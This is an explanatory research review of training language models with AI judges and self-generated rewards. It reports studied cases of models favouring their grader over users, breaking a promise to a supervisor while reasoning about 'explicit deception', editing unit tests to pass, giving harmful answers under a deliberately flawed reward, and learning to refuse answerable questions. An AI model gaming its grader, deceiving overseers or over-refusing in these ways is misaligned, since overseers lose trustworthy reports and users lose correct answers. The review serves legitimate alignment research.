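The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why so few verdicts are enough. Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer "Rome", which the judge rejects, and one answers "I don't know". The rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if abstaining earned 1. The policy could memorise which questions to skip, but "former state" is a simple pattern that covers them all.

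The policies distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. When Llama named the right capital, the OLMo judge rejected it 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. The Llama policies trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones. They declined to name even most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

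Less strict judges can cause the same loss. A developer might reasonably set the cut-off so that the judge accepts as many answers as an answer key would. With that setting, Llama lost an average of 42% of the former-state capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, although single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. It lost 3% with the Gemma judge and 7% with the OLMo judge. When the researchers set the twelve verdicts by hand at this level of strictness, Llama refused 5% of the capitals if the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% if it rejected all twelve.

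The problem extended beyond capitals. Yue and Vance noticed that the judges also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", and checked this on 2,569 new questions. Llama policies trained by strict judges refused 83% of the country questions they had previously answered correctly and confidently. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

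### Why the usual figures hid the loss

A developer would normally check how often the policy is right and how often it abstains. In the experiment where Llama refused either 5% or 90% of the former-state capitals, the policy that refused 90% abstained slightly less often across all new questions, at 6% compared with 8%. Its score fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but a developer without the other policy for comparison would not have known what the drop meant.

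Per 100 new questions, policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The strict judges hardly changed the number of these refusals but shifted them towards subjects the judges doubted, which is visible only when refusals are counted by type of question.

A jury didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than single judges did, but at the same strictness it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and Qwen lost 85% of the capitals and Llama 95%. A looser jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with one. *Judging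 the Judges* (2026), which trained policies on rubric scores from several judges, also warns that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not their shared ones.

Policies trained with better-informed judges, either Sonnet or a judge that saw the reference answers, kept all the capitals. Neither judge had a raised cut-off in those runs, though, and when Yue and Vance made the judge with references equally strict, it passed on its rejections too. Grading by program can also cause losses. On another set of questions, a program rejected 37–39% of right answers because they didn't match the answer key's wording. Those rejections fell on all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

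Because so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. They had the untrained policy answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above), and they refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals.

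The method works only if agreement among the policy's answers roughly tracks their accuracy. On one set of questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time when 20 to 25 of its answers agreed, so training on the vote made it answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions. Training with Sonnet as judge also gave a score 2.0 points higher than training on the vote, and the judge with references gave one 3.1 points higher, so a grader's knowledge still has some value.

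These results cover short factual answers and small policies trained with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed. Yue and Vance also looked for blind spots in judges that grade responses to open-ended requests, but those judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular subjects, so there was no blind spot to test. It is still unknown whether the effects of a judge's rejections spread in the same way through essays or agent tasks.

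### Traits that pass through scores alone

Some of a judge's preferences are unrelated to the task. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differ systematically in their values, even when trained on the same data. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" showed that a model can acquire another model's preference, such as a fondness for some animal, by imitating number sequences the other model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) asked whether this can happen when the policy sees no text from the other model and learns only from scores.

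The policies had 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the untrained policy that was either instructed to love a certain animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. It scored each list by the log of the probability that it would have produced the same list itself, and wrote no verdict. The policy trained on these scores with GRPO for 80 steps.

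Training on such scores changes a model in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran every experiment in pairs. The two runs had the same starting weights and prompts, but one judge loved sloths, say, and the other lemurs. Before and after training, the researchers measured $B$, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" in 40 sentences about the policy's own preferences. The transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

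$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big).$$

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of policy, judge, list type and animal pair. Two failed an initial check because the policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, they found transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%, always towards the judge's animal. Six of the 17 used lists of only numbers.

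The effects were small. Where transfer occurred, the relative probability of the two animal names differed between the paired runs by about 2% to 18%, which seldom affected what the policies wrote. The researchers sampled full answers in 12 of the combinations and saw a shift in choice in two, but neither shift was convincing after correcting for the number of tests.

An intervention showed which part of the reward was responsible. Kim and Choi scored each list with both judges, split the reward into the judges' average $c$ and half their difference $s$, and trained on

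$$r = c + \alpha s.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the reward is the ordinary one, and with $\alpha = 0$ both runs get the same reward. In the two combinations tested, setting $\alpha$ to 0 removed the transfer, although the policies moved just as far from their starting point. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variation.

The carriers turned out to be mundane. A judge that loved sloths slightly preferred invented words containing letters from "sloth", and each animal in the instructions also shifted the judge's taste for large or small numbers. Such a preference changes the policy's view of sloths only if it lands on the right lists. To a first approximation,

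$$\Delta S \propto \sum_i d_i k_i,$$

where $d_i$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give list $i$, and $k_i$ measures how far making that list more likely also makes "sloth" more likely. If the two are unrelated, the sum comes out near zero and nothing transfers. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the protection that ranking gives against extreme scores doesn't help here.

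The second factor depends on the policy's own weights, which probably explains why transfer failed when the judge was a different model. Judges from the other model family still showed their preference in their scores in 45 of the 46 combinations, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations, or with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, including those from the policy's own family.

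It is also doubtful that the model picks up an attitude from the judge, because much of the effect seems to come from having the animal's name in the prompt. The researchers reran six combinations with different instructions. Transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when it was only given text about the animal.

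Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked being rude, harsh or persuasive, in 12 combinations with 40 pairs of runs each. At the end of training, six combinations showed transfer, but in two of these the policy had moved away from the judge's trait. The clearest case was a Qwen policy that came to describe its own manner as harsher after a judge that liked being harsh had scored only invented words. Where the policies' implied choices between descriptions of themselves moved toward the judge's trait, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

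A judge in an ordinary pipeline returns a 1 or a 0, or a mark out of ten, which carries far less detail than a log-probability. That should reduce the transfer of hidden traits from judge to model, though nobody has yet shown by how much. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both graded their own answers, so policy and judge shared weights, the condition under which Kim and Choi found transfer.

### Does training make a model attend to its grader?

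A model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that optimises for doing the task well behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is broader than reward hacking, since a model can learn one trick, such as skipping a difficult test, without forming any view of its grader.

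Researchers fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook passages, to change its beliefs. In one version, the documents state that OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The documents only describe these preferences and never show a model acting on them. The researchers used documents instead of a simpler prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

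The conflict between grader and users is essential. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else probably wanted the same. With the two opposed, Højmark and colleagues compare how often a model uses a feature $f$ after each version:

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f),$$

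where $R$ is the share of programs with that feature and $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every test, except that the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

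They then applied it to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

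Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
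|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint became honest when it believed that the grader was rewarding honesty. The documents didn't teach it to deceive, since it already broke its promise nearly as often before it read any. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues selected for its clarity, the model recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasons that the grader will run the tests, writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then uses the tool. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

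Training that rewards cheating had an even stronger effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one exploit.

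These experiments concern rewards in general. The documents describe an automated code grader, and the cheating models learned from unit tests. In an older experiment that did involve AI graders, Anthropic taught a model about exploitable errors in the reward models used for RLHF and then trained it to exploit them, to see whether auditors could uncover the hidden objective. Højmark and colleagues report that models that had learned what reward models prefer generalised to behave accordingly. An AI judge that works from a rubric has many preferences for a policy to learn, so reward-seeking seems at least as likely with such a judge as with a set of tests, but nobody has yet run the o3 experiment with one.

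The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjusting before it worked reliably. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and it isn't clear how much that training would help. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its immediate scenario. A discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that reasoning about the reward process also increased when capabilities training followed safety training, though it hadn't studied this in depth. Gpt-oss-120b, a released model, already tended to favor the grader before Redwood did any work on it.

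Other developers' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

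### Does rewarded misbehaviour spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might also become less trustworthy elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic studied in a controlled setting how gaming a reward can, in principle, develop into worse behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) then studied reward hacking in realistic training environments. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of that work, training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts, and training prompts that made the hack count as intended behaviour partly prevented this. The hacking took place in coding environments, so this is again evidence about faulty rewards and not specifically about AI judges.

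In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) asked whether a model with a firmly trained character would resist such rewards. They taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution that included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking those rules in two kinds of reinforcement learning, one with an AI judge and one with coding environments that the model could cheat.

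In the first, a judge rewarded full and helpful answers to harmful requests, but only if the request was written as a mathematics problem. The researchers had deliberately designed the reward to be wrong, so the judge wasn't making a mistake. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in this form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Models whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay.

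The character training did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. In the rest, it often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

The behaviour spread little beyond its trigger. Harmful answers became somewhat more common when a request took the form of code, but hardly more common when it came as a story or in plain words. As in Yue and Vance's result, the policy linked the reward to a feature of the prompt. There was also some wider damage. All the models took harmful actions more often in a test where agents can turn against their own organisation. On a test of honesty, the original model lied more often than before, while the character-trained models showed barely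 any increase.

In the coding environments, the original model's rate of cheating on new tasks rose from 3% to 38% on one benchmark, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on a different test, which used written tasks whose grading could be gamed. Broad hostility on unrelated questions stayed near zero after both kinds of training. This outcome is milder than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues described, but the two studies differ in their models, environments and earlier training. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model.

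They also tried to counteract the faulty reward by mixing the coding tasks with conversations that an AI judge graded against the constitution, including questions about not gaming a metric. These conversations made up about a quarter of each training step, but the models cheated just as much on the coding benchmarks as they did without them.

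## Can a model improve by grading its own work?

A model can improve by grading its own work, at least for a while. In several experiments, models became much better at mathematics without an answer key, and early in training some improved as fast as models trained on the true answers. Much of the gain comes from the model more reliably giving answers it could already reach. In long runs, the reward often keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

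### Two accounts of self-improvement

Self-training can't create information a model doesn't already have, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. But a model may have knowledge that it can't easily use. Suppose the task is to make 29 from the numbers 3, 7 and 8. Finding a solution takes some searching, while checking that 3 × 7 + 8 = 29 takes one step. A model that checks better than it solves could sample many attempts, keep those it judges correct and train on them.

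Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage. Their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{filtered}}) - J(\pi),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the model's average accuracy and $J(\pi_{\text{filtered}})$ is its accuracy after its own verdicts have filtered or reweighted its answers. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 40% of all the answers were right but 75% of the accepted ones were, so a model judging itself that well would have a gap of 35 points. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

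Almost no checking method gave small models such as Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B a positive gap, although these models solved some of the problems. With certain methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. Sharpening can teach the model something useful if the ratings come from actually checking the answers, but if they only reflect how often or how confidently the model gives an answer, training may just make it produce the same answers more often.

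The two accounts predict different results. If checking brings out extra knowledge, training should help the model solve problems on which its most common answer is wrong, and the gains should continue as long as the model judges answers better than it produces them. If training only concentrates the model on the answers it already favours, the accuracy of a single attempt should rise only to that of its most common answer. Its answers should also become less varied, and the wrong answers it favours should become harder to correct.

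He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the second case for a reward that goes to whichever answer is most common. If a share $p$ of the model's answers agree with the most common one, the ideal update with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ raises that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right. With $\beta$ at 1, three full steps raise a share of 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the most common answer stays the same and every update raises its share.

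In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. For only three of the problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right. For the other 22, the model just became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

### A model that scores its own answers

The best-known early loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. Each round then had three steps:

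1. The model wrote four answers to each of a set of new prompts, which a separate, fixed model had composed.
2. It scored each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, using criteria such as relevance, clarity and expertise. The average was the answer's score.
3. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair, and the next model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model.

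GPT-4 compared the resulting models on 256 test prompts. The second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The rest were ties. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at grading. The model's win rate didn't improve in mathematics and logical reasoning, and they concluded that the method mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge. The comparison also relied on another AI judge, GPT-4, which may have shared some of the model's preferences.

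### Rewarding the most common answer

In mathematics, a model can grade its own answers by majority vote, without writing any judgments. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then used GRPO to train the model on 32 of those rollouts, with a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, though without their reference answers.

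Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The method did little for GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, where the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model hadn't simply memorised its own answers.

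Sharpening explains much of this, because a model that often gives the right answer but also gives several others can improve a lot by becoming more consistent. But Zuo and colleagues found that their models became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which should have been the limit if the answers to each problem were sharpened separately.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how a model can pass that limit. All problems in a batch change the same weights, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on how their errors add up across the batch. If the wrong labels on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined push grows as $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of problems, while the push from the correct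 labels grows as $B$ because they share a direction. Making the batch four times as large then halves the size of the error relative to the correct push.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that the vote and the true answers would each produce from the same rollouts. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch of 256 problems, the vote was wrong on 76 that had both right and wrong rollouts. The update as a whole still made right answers more likely on 82% of these.

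Errors cancel this way only if they differ from problem to problem. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true grades at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they instead flipped 20% according to length, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. An AI judge that prefers a certain style makes systematic errors like these, while the vote's errors seem to be mostly random.

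Training also had a real but modest effect on new problems. Before training, the majority answer of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on other problems with the majority vote as the reward, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone.

Training on true answers still gave a better model:

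| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain with majority vote | Gain with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Most common of 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Grading by majority vote mostly improved single answers, as sharpening predicts. Grading against true answers also improved the majority answer much more than the vote did. Doubling the batch size didn't close this gap, so errors in single updates probably don't explain it. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would if they were unrelated to each other, which may matter in a long training run.

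### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs short answers that a program can count, so it doesn't work for an essay. A reward for confidence can use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. For example, the reward can be the probability of the whole answer or a measure of how strongly the model favours a few next words over all others.

Huang and colleagues found that a model's confidence is useful for choosing among its own answers. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often gave better results than always taking the most likely next word. Training a model on the chosen answers kept some of this benefit and removed the need to sample many answers each time.

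*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the theory of a repeated loop with this kind of reward. In each round, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which also serves as the reference model. The ideal update is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, each round sharpens the distribution without checking any answers, by squaring each probability and then rescaling. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two.

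Training goes wrong in different ways depending on the reward. He et al. compared five such rewards, each with its own tuned settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each additional word lowers that probability. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.00003. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models got worse most slowly when trained with majority voting or "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all words as equally likely.

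Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that confidence is less reliable than a vote because a preference for confident answers applies to every problem, so the errors it causes don't cancel out. Even after they corrected for length, the cosine similarity between the self-certainty update and the correct one was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama models.

### How long the gains last

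Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for much longer. At first, its accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did with training on true answers. On DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance of training on true answers, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns full reward because all the answers agree.

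He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent such a collapse. For all five rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the batch size for each update and the number of rollouts. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and training with the most stable settings they found collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

The number of training problems made more difference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but learned to exploit the reward when trained on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else, but is more likely to learn a shortcut that works on every problem if it keeps seeing new ones. This would explain why training on a small test set, as in TTRL, looks safer than ordinary training. Even when the model's initial majority answer was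 wrong on nearly all of 32 problems, training on them improved its results on other tests.

Models also differ in how long they can train on their own votes before collapsing. He et al. trained seven models this way, with settings chosen to hasten collapse, and the models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. A short run of this kind, which needs no answer key, could therefore help a developer choose a starting model.

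Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trace such differences to earlier training. Qwen models could learn from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well, but not in graph puzzles. Llama models quickly reached high rewards in all three areas without improving much on new problems, and their reasoning often didn't support their answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model could also learn from these rewards after more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

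The damage from a collapse depends on the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting mainly taught a model to insert the same wrong final answer and left its scores on coding and general knowledge about the same. Rewards for confidence concentrated the model's probability on a few words and also affected its performance on those other tasks.

If a wrong answer wins the vote on a problem, each later round makes it more popular. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, which can correct a popular mistake. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem for warning signs that don't require a label, such as the size of the majority and how often the winning answer changes.

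Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse in three ways. In one, they checked progress on a labelled 1% of the problems to decide when to stop. In another, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by the size of the majority vote, and the model kept improving through three passes. In the third, they fixed the labels in advance using the original model's votes, which also kept training stable and gave similar results. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced much less of the correct update.

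### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on getting the answer right. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones. The effect depends on the model. Wilson and colleagues note that it occurs in Qwen models, which are also used in most experiments on self-generated rewards.

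A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. If a coin toss decides each reward, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the average update is also zero. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that updates from such a reward shared no consistent direction with updates from the correct reward, however large the batch. Any gain must come from something else, such as a side effect of the training procedure that strengthens a habit the model already had. Contamination is another possible source, because a model that saw the test problems during pretraining may need only a small update to recall their answers.

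Formatting can also make a model look better at reasoning. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from confidence rewards to learning the required output format. If a grading program counts only boxed answers, a model that learns to box its answers scores higher without solving any new problems.

A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that it learned mathematics from its own grades. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the rise occurs anyway, and testing a second model family would show whether the result is general. TTRL also raised the Llama models' scores and most of the Mistral models' scores, though usually by less than Qwen's. Yue and Vance's own-vote reward for teaching models when to abstain also worked with both Qwen and Llama.

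### Models that set their own tasks

A model that trains on its own grades can also write its own problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model proposes coding problems of suitable difficulty and then tries to solve them. Running the code produces the correct results, so the model needs no human-written problems or solutions, and it can't earn a reward by agreeing with itself. Because a program checks a strong model's work as reliably as a weak one's, He and colleagues count this as an external reward. But the program checks only whether a solution is correct, so it doesn't ensure that the problems are varied or worth learning from.

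R-Zero (2025) doesn't use the program. One model proposes problems and another solves them, and the solver is rewarded when its answer matches the majority vote. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repeating itself. About half the rollouts on such a problem match the majority, which gives GRPO plenty of contrast.

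But the vote is less reliable at this level than on problems where nearly all answers agree. A solver's answers may disagree because a problem is hard, or because it is ambiguous or has no answer, and the proposer earns the same reward in each case. Since the solver learns from votes, the risk of collapse found by Shafayat and colleagues applies here too, and the stream of new problems could make it worse.

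He and colleagues also tested whether a model's own checks could replace the program. They trained Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles like the one above, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. The model wrote a solution, then judged whether it was correct when prompted separately. Using this judgment as the reward worked much better than rewarding confidence. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge, but it then recovered while the policy kept improving.

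The judge still had to be competent. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version worked with only one. Countdown is also an unusually favourable test, since the solution contains everything the judge needs to check.

### Training and checking the judge

A judge that stays the same while the policy improves may eventually stop providing useful feedback. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this concern motivated Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up to Yuan and colleagues' work. In Meta-Rewarding, the same model answers prompts, judges the answers, and judges its own judgements. It learns from preferences between judgements as well as between answers, with a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

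DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) applies a related idea to mathematical proofs. DeepSeek trained a verifier alongside the model that writes the proofs, checked the verifier's work, and used the results of self-verification as rewards. Proofs suit this approach because the verifier can identify a faulty step and a second check can test whether the fault is real. DeepSeek-V4's joint training of policy and judge follows the same reasoning.

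An extra layer of checking helps only if it catches mistakes that the first layer misses. If the model has learned a false theorem, it may use the theorem in a proof, accept it when verifying the proof, and approve that verdict when checking the verification.

### More convincing, not more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model grades its own work without reference answers. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged whether each answer was correct. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program compared answers with the correct ones, but only to measure the result.

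After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs on all 1,319 test problems. Further rounds changed little, and the judge still accepted about 90% after five. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

A control run rewarded responses that matched the correct answer, with everything else unchanged. In that run, the judge's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by three points. The false rise therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO.

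A simple calculation limits the size of the gap. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-a,$$

because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the term after the minus sign can't be negative. More simply, a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. The limit holds for any judge, so the finding is how close self-play came to it:

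| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

For the first two rows, Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode and made it return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This artificial restriction kept its accuracy near 20% on problems that the same model, acting as a judge, could solve 93% of the time. With normal reasoning, the policy made far fewer mistakes and had less to gain from disguising them. The results in the first two rows therefore apply to tasks near the limit of a policy's ability, not to ordinary GSM8K training.

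### Why more judges didn't help

Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families mark the same answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. Before self-play, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers. After self-play, it accepted an average of 65% across three runs, and 55% in the lowest run, although the policy had trained against only the Qwen judge.

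When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Panels fail in this way when all their members tend to accept wrong answers with the same features. Suppose half of the wrong answers look polished and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the polished ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. All three accept the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated, because they all tend to accept the polished ones. If training makes every wrong answer polished, the figure rises to 73%.

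### Making the judge answer first

The judge's usual instructions already included solving the problem independently. When Zhou also explicitly told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

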